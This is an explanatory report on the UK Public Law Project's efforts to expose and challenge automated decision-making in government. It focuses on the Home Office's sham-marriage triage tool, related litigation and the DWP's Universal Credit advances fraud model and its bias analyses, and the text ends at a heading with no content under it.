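# The Public Law Project and its tracking of automated decision-making in UK government

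## The charity, its leaders and the law on automated decisions

The Public Law Project (PLP) is a legal charity that works in England and Wales to get public bodies to make decisions lawfully and fairly. Public law governs how the state uses its powers, such as when a minister sets immigration policy or an official stops someone's benefits. Officials increasingly use algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, score or decide cases, often without telling the people affected. Since about 2020, part of PLP's work has been to try to find out where officials use these tools and to challenge uses that look unlawful.

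The charity dates from 1990. Open Charities' *THE PUBLIC LAW PROJECT*, which reproduces official data, gives its formal purpose as bringing the protection of public law to people who cannot readily get it because of poverty, disadvantage or discrimination. Public Law Project's *Who we are* lists its methods as casework and litigation, research, policy advocacy, events and training. Its lawyers generally take test cases, which can settle a principle for many people besides the client. Civil Society's *Shameem Ahmad* (2024), an interview with PLP's chief executive, describes one of these cases. PLP went to court to stop K, a single mother of two children with special educational needs, from having to repay £8,600 in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the benefits system, had overpaid her, apparently because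 of a fault in its computer system.

### Money

PLP is a small organisation, with 27 employees in the year to March 2025, down from 35 two years earlier. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE PUBLIC LAW PROJECT* lists income of £1.97 million and spending of £1.98 million for that year, the third in a row in which PLP spent more than it received. Donations and legacies made up £1.32 million of the income. The funders PLP thanks on its website are mostly charitable trusts, including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the Baring Foundation and the Legal Education Foundation. PLP also has a contract with the Legal Aid Agency, which pays for legal help for people who cannot afford it, but all its government contracts together brought in only about £78,000, or 4% of income.

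In June 2026 the National Lottery Community Fund awarded PLP more than £3.5 million over five years. That averages over £700,000 a year, more than a third of the charity's 2024–25 income. According to Public Law Project's *National Lottery funding supports PLP’s work to tackle inequality* (2026), the money will pay for strategic legal challenges, communications and joint research with communities. The work will centre on a Community Knowledge Exchange, in which community groups, lawyers, researchers and decision makers are to work together. The announcement does not mention automation, so any benefit to PLP's work on automated decisions will depend on what the community partners choose to pursue.

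### Leadership

Jo Hickman, a solicitor, ran PLP until December 2022. Public Law Project's *Shameem Ahmad to join PLP as new CEO in 2023* (2022) records that she had been there for 13 years, seven of them as director. Shameem Ahmad took over as chief executive in January 2023. Ahmad had been an adviser at the Treasury and worked in the legal team at Liberty, the civil liberties group. She trained at the City of London firm Herbert Smith Freehills and became a senior associate in its public law team, then left to be director of advocacy at the Black Equity Organisation, an anti-racism charity she had helped to set up. She told Civil Society that she grew up on a council estate, in a family on benefits and next door to asylum seekers. PLP's work on automation mostly concerns benefit claimants and migrants.

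Jamie Peters became interim chief executive at the start of October 2025 to cover Ahmad's parental leave. He had been interim chief executive of the environmental group Friends of the Earth for the previous 15 months. When Public Law Project (2025) announced the appointment, its chair spoke of working with Peters "over the year ahead", but the arrangement seems to have lasted slightly longer. The conference programme from Public Law Project (2026) listed Peters as interim chief executive and scheduled him to open the event on 13 October 2026. By 29 November, Public Law Project's *PLP Staff* page listed Ahmad as chief executive and no longer listed Peters. The page had been updated recently, since it included a colleague who had joined that month, so Ahmad almost certainly returned between those two dates.

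Jonathan Senker chairs the trustees. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE PUBLIC LAW PROJECT* lists his appointment date as 1 November 2023. He was the founding chief executive of VoiceAbility, a charity whose advocates help people to be heard when they use public services.

PLP's legal and research teams share the work on automation. Ariane Adam was legal director during its earlier years. Victoria Pogge von Strandmann, who joined as legal director in 2024, has practised public law for almost two decades, specialising in the rights of children, young people and migrants. She previously headed a public law and human rights team in private practice. Arianne Griffith, the research director, also joined in 2024, from the campaign group Global Witness, where she led a team pressing for European Union legislation on corporate accountability. Caroline Selman, a senior research fellow, is the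 researcher closest to the subject. She leads PLP's project on AI in immigration and asylum, and a study of whether transparency rules can make automated decisions fairer and more lawful.

### What PLP objects to

PLP uses the term automated decision-making (ADM) for any use of software to make, recommend or inform an official decision, whether or not a person signs it off. In *Governance of AI*, its written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the charity said it was "not opposed in principle" to ADM and accepted that software can make decisions quicker and more consistent.

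PLP's complaints are about secrecy and large-scale error. An official who misreads a rule harms the people whose cases they handle, but a faulty program can repeat the mistake in every case it processes. PLP's evidence gave the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent computer-generated debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom owed nothing. After a class action, about 430,000 of the recipients were due a total of more than A$1.7 billion in financial benefits.

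The charity has sometimes taken a less even tone. When she was appointed in 2022, Ahmad complained of state decisions "being blithely handed over to opaque algorithms". On its current page for policy makers, PLP offers advice on how ADM can be "a force for good" under proper regulation. The two statements are compatible, but someone who had read only the first might not realise that PLP thinks ADM can be beneficial.

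### Finding out what the state uses

People cannot challenge a system they do not know exists, so PLP relies mainly on FOI requests, which are requests for official information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The public body must release the requested information it holds unless one of the Act's exemptions applies. PLP used such requests, for instance, to obtain a Home Office document on the software that picks out suspected sham marriages for investigation.

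The exemption PLP meets most often is section 31, which covers information whose release would be likely to prejudice law enforcement, including the prevention or detection of crime and the operation of immigration controls. Such information can be withheld only if the public interest in avoiding that harm also outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The Home Office and the DWP have typically argued that people who knew how a tool worked could "game the system".

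PLP gave the committee two replies. First, some characteristics, such as race or nationality, cannot be gamed because nobody can change them to suit an algorithm. Second, a list of criteria is little help to people trying to cheat if they don't know how the software combines them, a point PLP took from the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg. These replies do not apply to every refusal, since a fraud check that looked for a particular pattern of payments would be easier to evade once claimants knew of it. But the replies do show why a department should consider each criterion separately, and PLP complained that departments tended to issue blanket refusals instead.

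Much of what PLP asks for consists of impact assessments, which officials write about their own systems:

- An equality impact assessment (EIA) examines how a system affects groups that the Equality Act 2010 protects, such as people of a particular race, sex or disability. The Home Office document on marriages was an EIA, and it included a graph of how often the software flagged couples of certain nationalities.
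- A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) examines the risks to people's personal data. A department that planned to match benefit claims against bank records would use one to set out which records it needed, why it needed them and how it would guard against leaks and false matches.

Data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. The Equality Act does not specifically require an equality impact assessment (EIA), but public bodies commonly write one to show that they have considered equality. Public bodies do not routinely have to publish either document, so PLP has to ask for them.

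The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the government's own format for describing the algorithmic tools that public bodies use, including what each tool does and how it affects decisions. The government publishes the completed records in an online repository.

### Grounds for a challenge

The usual way to contest a government decision in court is judicial review, in which a judge tests whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. For example, in the 1970s a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives. The education secretary thought the council had too little time left to select pupils, and ordered it to go ahead with the plan. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) recounts how Lord Diplock, instead of judging which type of school was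 better, asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not, because he never established whether the council could run an adequate selection without the teachers who were refusing to cooperate. A court that finds a decision unlawful usually cancels it and leaves the public body to decide again, and the public body may reach the same decision.

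Indirect discrimination is a particularly suitable ground for challenging software. It occurs when a body applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and the body cannot justify it. Suppose a program flags every claimant who has changed address three times in two years. The rule does not use nationality, but it would probably flag recent arrivals in the country more often, and the department would have to show that it was a proportionate way of catching fraud. The claimant would first need figures, because only a comparison between groups can show the disadvantage. The Home Office's former visa-sorting tool was cruder because it openly used nationality as a reason to rate an application as high risk. The Home Office suspended it after two other organisations, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, began a legal challenge.

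Public bodies also owe a public sector equality duty under the Equality Act, which obliges them to have "due regard" to equality in everything they do. They cannot pass that responsibility to a software supplier. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty in its use of live facial recognition because the force had not done all it reasonably could to meet it. The courts had heard expert evidence that such technology can be less accurate on women and people of colour when its training data under-represents them. A claimant can win without proving that the software is biased, because the test is how much effort the body made to find out.

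### Decisions with and without a person

Unlike the rest of public law, data protection law gives special protection against solely automated decisions, which are those with no meaningful human involvement. The ordinary rules apply to decisions that a person makes with the help of software.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 redrew the protection. Before it, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine took alone. There were exceptions for consent, for contracts and for decisions that other legislation authorised. The 2025 Act, on which PLP lobbied Parliament, replaced that article with four:

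| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person |
| 22B | Keeps tight limits on solely automated decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin |
| 22C | Sets the safeguards for significant decisions that are solely automated |
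| 22D | Lets ministers make regulations on, among other things, what counts as meaningful human involvement |

The change generally permits automated decisions, subject to safeguards, where the law previously restricted them with some exceptions. This does not apply where the data is especially sensitive. Huq dates the safeguards in Article 22C to 5 February 2026. Under them, the person affected must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

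If a council's software rejects an application for housing support and sends the letter itself, the applicant has all four safeguards. If an officer weighs the file and the software's score before refusing, Article 22C does not apply, even if the score was the deciding factor. The safeguards therefore depend on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. In its evidence to the committee, PLP warned of automation bias, the well-documented tendency of people to trust computers too much. An officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds is arguably not meaningfully involved, but an applicant who sees only a signed letter has little means of showing this.

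Where a person does take the decision, Huq argues that the *Tameside* principle can fill part of the gap. The principle requires officials to inform themselves properly before they decide, so on Huq's argument those who rely heavily on a recommendation should also look into whether the system behind it is suitable and reliable. This is not yet a settled rule, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that so lenient a test is adequate for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is flexible enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it becomes to know nothing about it. On either view, the claimant must first discover that software played a part, and Public Law Project told the committee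 that the people affected rarely do.

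## Home Office systems: marriage screening and asylum tools, 2019–2026

In April 2019 the Home Office began using a new triage tool, a program that sorts cases by risk, to choose which engaged couples to investigate for a sham marriage. In immigration law, a marriage is a sham if the couple have no genuine relationship and at least one of them is marrying to get round immigration controls. According to the BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, the department wanted to make investigations more efficient and cut costs. PLP sent its first information request about the tool in November 2020. The resulting dispute led to two tribunal decisions and a threat of judicial review, but five of the tool's original eight criteria are still secret.

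### From notice to investigation

A couple who want to marry first give notice at a register office. The registrar must refer them to the Home Office if either partner is a foreign national who has limited or no immigration status, or cannot show an exemption such as settled status or a fiancé visa. Registrars must also report any marriage they suspect is a sham. In England and Wales, the details go electronically to a Home Office unit, which runs them through the triage tool. The unit's staff sort referrals from Scotland and Northern Ireland by hand against the same risk factors, according to the Home Office's *Marriage investigations* (2025).

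Three of the original criteria are public: unusual behaviour that the registrar noticed, the number of journeys the couple have made together, and the age gap between them, which the tool measures in days. The Home Office's statutory guidance, *Marriage and civil partnership referral and investigation scheme* (2025), also lists factors that the department's risk profiles "may" include, such as overstaying a visa, a criminal conviction, an earlier application with a different partner, and an official record that one of the couple is dead. The department has not disclosed whether any of these are among the withheld criteria.

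Couples who pass (a "green" rating) can marry after the normal 28-day notice period if there is no other legal obstacle. If a couple fail (a "red" rating), a trained official is supposed to review everything the department knows about them and decide whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect a sham. The Home Office can open an investigation only after that, and the official may decide against one because of workload or other priorities.

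An investigation extends the notice period to 70 days. Officers interview the partners separately and can demand documents and photographs. They then decide whether the couple cooperated and whether the relationship is genuine. Partners who refuse to cooperate without a reasonable excuse cannot marry on that notice, though they can give notice again. Partners who cooperate can marry even if the officers conclude the relationship is a sham, but the Home Office may then refuse or cancel their permission to stay and try to remove them from the country.

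The Home Office does not find a sham in most of the marriages it investigates. openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* gives figures for 2016 to 2022, a period that includes the system before the current tool. Registrars referred 107,432 cases. The Home Office extended the notice period in about 15,000 of them and found 1,319 sham marriages. Even if every sham was among the extended cases, more than nine in ten investigations ended without such a finding. Some of those couples may have given up on marrying, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often suspicion was misplaced.

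### How old bias could carry over

The Home Office built the tool using machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The past cases were marriage referrals from a three-year period, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination*. PLP later learned that the tool was a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. Each tree puts a case through a series of simple tests, such as whether the age gap exceeds a certain number of days, and the model combines the trees' results into a single rating. A particular couple's failure is hard to explain because the rating may depend on a combination of features spread over many trees.

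The department wanted the model to leave less room for explicit discrimination than its earlier system, which applied fixed rules. But the model learned from officials' conclusions under that system, some of which may have been wrong. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence for PLP in the First-tier Tribunal case *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2023), described how this could happen. If investigators wrongly believed that a ten-year age gap was much more suspicious than a five-year one, they would investigate couples with the larger gap more rigorously and label more of them as shams. A model trained on the results would treat the larger gap as a warning sign, and the records would appear to support it.

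Binns pointed out that a model can be unfair even if nobody involved was prejudiced. A large age gap between partners might be a good sign of a sham marriage in most of the population but ordinary in a small community. The model with the fewest errors overall could then make more errors about that community. Binns could not tell from the disclosed documents which of these problems, if any, affected the triage tool.

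### Failure rates by nationality

The Home Office answered PLP's first request in under three weeks with a redacted equality impact assessment. Public Law Project (2021) announced the main findings that February. The assessment's graph showed that the tool failed between 20% and 25% of couples in which one partner was Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian. The failure rate was around 15% for couples with a Pakistani partner and 10% for those with an Indian partner.

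The Home Office told the Bureau that the tool was "not indirectly biased". In the assessment, it explained that couples with these nationalities were more likely to meet the combination of criteria that produced a fail. This describes how the difference arises but does not justify it, and Binns knew of no justification from the department.

The gap does not prove that the tool is unfair, because the rate of sham marriage may vary between nationalities. When the Home Office wrote the assessment, a marriage between two EU citizens did not need a referral. The tool would normally have assessed a Bulgarian or Greek only if they were marrying someone from outside Europe, who could gain a right to live in the UK under EU law through the marriage. Sham marriages may have been more common among these couples.

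PLP also argued that the failure rates did not match each nationality's share of migration to the UK. This is a weaker point, because a failure rate already accounts for how many couples of each nationality the tool assessed. Joe Tomlinson, a law professor and former PLP research director who compared the figures, accepted that the population data was not directly relevant. openDemocracy later reported a more useful comparison by PLP, which found that marriages involving an Albanian were almost twice as likely to lead to an investigation as those involving a Bangladeshi, the next highest nationality.

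### The fight over the criteria

PLP asked for the full list of criteria, but not for the weight the tool gave to each. The Home Office refused under section 31, the law enforcement exemption. It argued that if the criteria were released, couples would change their behaviour to avoid suspicion, and criminal gangs who arrange sham marriages could sell advice on how to pass. The Information Commissioner's Office (2022), which regulates freedom of information, upheld the refusal.

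While PLP was appealing, the Home Office released two of the listed criteria, shared travel and the age gap. An official explained that the age gap might indirectly discriminate by age, so the public had an interest in seeing how the department justified it. PLP replied that the same reasoning applied to nationality and called on the department to release the rest.

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Commissioner, dismissed PLP's case on 1 February 2023. Its members had seen the withheld criteria in private and thought it predictable that people would change their behaviour or answers if the criteria were published. They accepted there would be "some indirect discrimination", but doubted that publishing the criteria would help anyone understand it. They suggested judicial review instead, noting that PLP had shown the discrimination without the criteria.

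The remark about discrimination, which PLP has quoted prominently, is not a ruling that the tool is unlawful. The Home Office was not a party to the appeal, and the tribunal did not examine whether the department could justify the difference between nationalities. The suggestion of judicial review was also of limited help. Binns had explained that it is difficult to judge a justification without knowing the criteria, because one has to ask whether other criteria would have done the job with less harm.

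PLP appealed again and lost on every ground in the Upper Tribunal (*Public Law Project v Information Commissioner*, 2024). The Upper Tribunal can correct only errors of law, so Judge Zachary Citron did not decide afresh whether the public should see the criteria.

PLP mainly argued that the first tribunal had no evidence of anyone gaming a comparable system, neglected the expert evidence and gave inadequate reasons. Citron held that a prediction about future behaviour could rest on the context and on the reasoned opinions of the Home Office and the Commissioner. The experts had urged the tribunal to assess the risk of each criterion separately, but they had not seen the withheld criteria and did not specialise in sham marriages. They also focused on couples who change their behaviour, and said less about couples who lie or gangs that select couples likely to pass. Citron considered the tribunal's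 reasons brief but sufficient.

PLP also objected that the tribunal had deferred to the Home Office by calling it "best placed" to assess the harm. Citron read the phrase as giving weight to the department's expertise, which the tribunal was allowed to do.

Three further grounds concerned the public interest:

- PLP said there was no evidence that the Home Office had "thought carefully" about what to release. Citron replied that this made no difference, because the tribunal had to weigh the public interest for itself.
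- PLP argued that once the tribunal had accepted there was indirect discrimination, it should have favoured disclosure. Citron held that the discrimination was relevant but did not have to decide the outcome.
- The tribunal had pointed to people's right under data protection law to information about automated decisions. PLP objected that exemptions for immigration and crime effectively removed this right. Citron agreed that the tribunal should have dealt with the exemptions, but found that the point had not been decisive.

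The last ground concerned a request that the Commissioner had overlooked. PLP believed that the Home Office held more analysis of the effects on different nationalities, such as the figures behind the graph. It had raised this in its complaint, but the Commissioner's decision did not deal with it, and the Commissioner later apologised. The First-tier Tribunal treated it as a new request outside the appeal. Citron said this reasoning was wrong, because the complaint had included the point and the tribunal could have considered it if the Commissioner had made a decision on it. Because the Commissioner had not, PLP had nothing to appeal against and lost this ground. Citron noted that PLP might have been able to seek judicial review of the Commissioner.

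The Information Commissioner's Office lists a refusal of permission to appeal alongside the Upper Tribunal case. The First-tier Tribunal had given permission for the appeal to the Upper Tribunal, so the refusal probably concerns a further appeal to the Court of Appeal.

### The threat of judicial review

PLP had already begun the other route. On 16 February 2023 it sent the Home Office a pre-action letter, the formal warning that comes before a claim for judicial review. Public Law Project gave four grounds:

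- The tool appeared to discriminate indirectly by nationality.
- The Home Office did not appear to have met its public sector equality duty.
- Secrecy about the tool breached the transparency rules in data protection law.
- If officials did not review every fail, the department was breaking its own policy and leaving to a machine a decision that the Immigration Act 2014 gives to the Home Secretary.

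The Home Office said publicly that it took abuse of the immigration routes for partners "very seriously", but Local Government Lawyer reported that it did not comment on the claims in the letter. According to an article published by the Legal Action Group, PLP learned from the department's private replies that the tool now used six criteria instead of eight, and that officials had reviewed every red case since "at least the end of 2021". The department did not explain when or why it had changed the criteria, or whether it still used the three known ones.

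If that account of the reviews is right, it answers most of the fourth ground. But the department's guidance of 30 December 2021 still said the notice period of a couple who failed the screening "will be extended". The current version says it "may be extended" after extra scrutiny by a decision maker. In June 2023, four months after PLP's letter, the Home Office's *Marriage and civil partnership referral and investigation scheme* (2023) clarified that the risk profiles could use nationality only with a minister's authorisation. The department did not link the revision to PLP's challenge.

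No outcome of the threatened judicial review appears to be public, and no court is known to have decided whether the tool's effect on different nationalities is lawful. The change of criteria made a claim harder to prepare, because PLP had spent more than two years gathering evidence about a version no longer in use.

### The visa streaming tool

The earlier challenge to the Home Office's visa "streaming tool" had produced a quicker result. The tool rated visa applications red, amber or green, and "suspect nationality" was one factor that could lead to a red rating. In its *Written evidence (NTL0046)* to a House of Lords inquiry in 2021, the Public Law Project said that red applications received more sceptical scrutiny, took longer and were more likely to fail. Martha Dark of Foxglove, one of the two groups behind the challenge, told the Bureau that the tool could create a feedback loop,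 in which past refusals helped keep a country on the list of suspect nationalities and being on the list led to more refusals. The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020 and promised a review.

Those challengers could point to nationality as an open reason for treating people worse. The law generally does not allow organisations to justify such direct discrimination, although ministers can authorise some of it in immigration. PLP could point only to a difference in results, which the Home Office might be able to justify. In a doctoral thesis on the department's technology, Narita (2024) concludes that both tools reinforced racial inequality, whether or not nationality was a direct input. That may be true, but the legal case against the triage tool is harder to prove.

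### Estimating age from a face

PLP's current project on AI in immigration also covers facial age estimation, which the Home Office has not yet introduced at the border. The software compares a photograph with patterns it has learned from the faces of people whose ages are known. The Home Office announced in July 2025 that it planned to use the technology on asylum seekers whose age is in doubt, and has since delayed the launch to 2027.

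Many asylum seekers arrive without documents that prove their age, so Home Office officers have to decide whether to treat them as children. Ministers believe the software will help officers make better-informed decisions and strengthen safeguards for children, Courthouse News reported. They also want to identify adults who pretend to be under 18. The Home Office told WIRED for *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks* that the software would not "replace or overrule human judgment", and that in uncertain cases the department would treat people as children until it had assessed them further.

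PLP's staff page mentions its concerns about the plan but does not set them out. Human Rights Watch's *UK: Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2026) introduces an open letter in which more than 60 groups warned of the risks of discrimination, inaccuracy and loss of privacy and criticised a lack of transparency. Foxglove (2026), in its announcement of the letter, notes that the Home Office has admitted that the software's performance can vary.

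The strongest evidence against the plan comes from the government's own tests. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, working with *The Independent*, obtained an internal report showing that the systems regularly mistook children for adults. The tests also appeared to show serious bias affecting the largest group of migrants assessed for age in 2025. A child whom officials treat as an adult can lose legal protections and end up in an adult detention centre.

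The promise to give people the benefit of the doubt would prevent some of these mistakes, but only where an officer recognises that there is doubt. If the software estimates with high confidence that a 17-year-old is 23, the officer may see no reason to doubt it. PLP had similarly warned in Free Movement's *Home Office refuses to explain secret sham marriage algorithm* (2021) that an investigator who knew of a couple's red rating might be predisposed to see a sham marriage. An officer guessing a stranger's age with little other evidence could be at least as susceptible to the software's influence.

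### Tools for caseworkers

The Home Office has also tested two AI tools for the officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview. The other searches and summarises the department's policy documents on the countries people have fled. In the pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were too flawed to use. Those flaws were noticed, but a fluent summary that leaves out a date or a threat is more dangerous because the official may not think to check the transcript, and a claim can depend on such details. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, has examined the asylum tools separately from PLP.

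Another system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends enforcement action against migrants, which can include returning them to their home countries. The campaign group Privacy International has investigated it separately from PLP. In *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say*, Booth (2024) reported that campaigners feared officials could rubber-stamp its recommendations, which cover children as well as adults. The government replied that IPIC helped it prioritise work and that a person remained responsible for each decision.

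The value of that assurance depends on what the person does. In its 2021 data protection impact assessment for IPIC, the Home Office referred to "ongoing reviews and testing" to catch incorrect recommendations. In a later information request, which the Information Commissioner's Office considered, the Home Office was asked how often these reviews took place and whether they covered every recommendation or only a random sample. It was also asked for the training materials meant to ensure caseworkers used the tool correctly.

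## Fraud-detection models in the benefits system, 2022–2026

New claimants of Universal Credit can wait up to six weeks for their first payment. Those who need money sooner can ask the DWP for an advance, a loan of up to their estimated first payment, and the department recovers it from later payments. In 2024–25 the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. The department uses a machine-learning model to check requests for signs of fraud, and since 2022 PLP has been trying to find out whether the model treats claimants fairly.

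### How the model works

Claimants once had to attend an appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. The DWP later let people apply online. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments, found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the online service's first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The DWP responded with new controls, including the model.

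The department describes the model in an ATRS record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which it published in December 2025. The process has three steps:

1. The DWP trains the model on past advances and their outcomes, so that it learns which features of a claim tended to go with fraud.
2. When someone requests an advance, the model uses the details of their Universal Credit claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent.
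3. If the model rates the risk as high, the request goes to an official, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it.

The official does not see the score and does not know that the model picked the case. The DWP also mixes in some requests that the model did not rate as high risk. These precautions should reduce automation bias. The Home Office's marriage screening has no obvious equivalent, since officials there know when a couple has failed. But the DWP does not publish the proportions, and if most of the requests are high risk, officials may come to expect fraud anyway.

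Claimants can appeal against a refusal or ask for another advance, and a refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim. The DWP left 17 fields of the record blank under the law enforcement exemption, including those on the training data and how often it uses the model.

### How the model came to light

PLP had sent the DWP many FOI requests about automation in Universal Credit, but the department refused to give details. In July 2022 the DWP disclosed in its annual accounts that it was trialling a machine-learning model on Universal Credit advances, and an NAO report confirmed this. PLP believed this was the first confirmation that the department used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. Ariane Adam, PLP's legal director at the time, warned that the model could carry over errors and prejudice from past cases.

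Other people who asked about the DWP's systems also had little success. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) studied 51 FOI requests about the department's automated fraud detection, made through WhatDoTheyKnow since 2018. The DWP fully answered seven. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office.

PLP also gave evidence in 2022 to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine how the government spends money. It recommended that the DWP publish its impact assessments, tell people when an automated tool had contributed to a decision about them, and plan how to put things right when a tool led to an unfair decision. The committee recommended only that the department report to Parliament every year, which PLP considered too weak.

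By mid-2023 the DWP was piloting four more models, which looked for undeclared partners, undeclared savings, and errors in claimants' housing costs and self-employed earnings. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reported that senior officials had told the Public Accounts Committee the technology was still learning and was showing bias against some claimants. That December, the committee's report, *The Department for Work & Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2022–23* (2023), found that the DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning" on claimants. The department had not told the public how many advance requests its algorithm had reviewed, and its own checks for bias had been "largely inconclusive". The committee asked it to report how many legitimate claims the tools delayed or reduced, and whether particular groups were affected.

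The committee had drawn on PLP's evidence. In its summary of that evidence, PLP said that one system had discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. This was a firmer conclusion than the NAO's. Currie and Spring quote the NAO as finding "some evidence of bias toward older claimants" in some of the models. They report that the NAO expected this bias because fraudsters often claim to be over 25 to get a higher rate of benefit.

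The DWP promised to publish its fairness analyses in its accounts for 2023–24. But the accounts, released in July 2024, contained only a brief statement that the results raised no immediate concerns. The department gave its usual reason for withholding the details, that they would help fraudsters. In *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the Public Law Project accused the department of failing to keep its promise.

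### The analysis released in 2024

PLP obtained the missing analysis under FOI law. The DWP had completed the 11-page document in February 2024. Currie and Spring found that the department then refused two requests for an assessment of this kind before releasing a redacted copy in August.

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysts tested age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found statistically significant disparities for all four. The disparities appeared both in how often the model referred people and in what officials decided afterwards. The analysts did not test race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

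The redactions hid which ages and nationalities the model referred more often, and whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly singled out. The DWP still had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", even for the groups it had not tested, reasoning that the same safeguards protected everyone. This reasoning is weak because an official's review may prevent a wrongful refusal, but it cannot prevent the model from referring one group more often than another. Caroline Selman of PLP accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach.

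To illustrate what this kind of analysis measures, suppose a model scores 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, and officials investigate everyone it flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants flagged | 100 | 150 |
| Flagging rate | 10% | 15% |
| Flagged claimants who prove fraudulent | 60 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 40% |
| Claimants wrongly flagged | 40 | 90 |

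The model flags Group B one and a half times as often as Group A. Officials find 60 fraudsters in each group, so the extra checks uncover no additional fraud that might justify them. All 50 extra flags in Group B fall on innocent people, giving it more than twice as many wrongly flagged claimants as Group A. The table cannot show how many fraudsters the model missed, because officials would also have to check people it did not flag.

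### The assessment published in 2025

In January 2025, the Public Accounts Committee said it remained concerned about the effect of machine learning on protected groups and vulnerable claimants, the Big Issue reported. The DWP replied that its use of the technology was defensible, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. That July, the department published a much fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025.

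The DWP compared each group with the largest group in the same category, such as non-UK nationals with UK nationals. It divided the group's rate by the largest group's rate, so 1 means no difference. In the invented example, Group B would score 1.5 for referral (15% divided by 10%) and 0.67 for correct referral (40% divided by 60%). The DWP called a difference "notable" if the result was below 0.8 or above 1.25.

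| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

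The model referred people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35–44. The DWP advised caution about this figure because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data.

The DWP treated a group's result as good if its referral rate and the share of those referrals that were correct were both higher or both lower than for other claimants, since more fraud in a group could explain more referrals. Claimants under 35 met this test, but those over 44 did not, because the model referred them more often even though their referrals were less likely to be correct. The DWP admitted that the model did not seem to be "working as effectively as we would expect". It promised to retrain the model and then measure the differences by age and nationality again. Overall, it concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it could reasonably keep using the model in the meantime.

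The result for nationality is harder to interpret. About the same share of referrals was correct for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so the extra referrals of non-UK nationals, unlike the extra flags in Group B, led to more refusals. They also made requests from non-UK nationals more than twice as likely to undergo a check that found nothing wrong. The DWP pointed out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high rate of fraud in a category does not mean that its genuine members are dishonest, but those members still face the additional checks.

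The DWP's test was also lenient. It counted the result for couples as good because both figures were below 1. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

Another problem is that "correct" here means only that an official refused to pay. The DWP would therefore count a mistaken refusal as a success for the model, and retraining could then perpetuate the mistake, as Reuben Binns had warned about the Home Office's marriage tool.

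Age was the only protected characteristic the DWP tested. It gets most of its equality data from optional questions, and too few of the people the model referred had answered them to meet the department's 70% threshold. The DWP also stated that couple status, reported illness and nationality were not protected characteristics and could not act as proxies for any. But the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race. Trendall reported that Amnesty International told the committee the DWP might have created systems that were "untestable for discrimination".

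The DWP published only relative figures, so unlike with the invented groups, nobody outside the department can calculate how many innocent people the model referred.

### Whether the model is worth its costs

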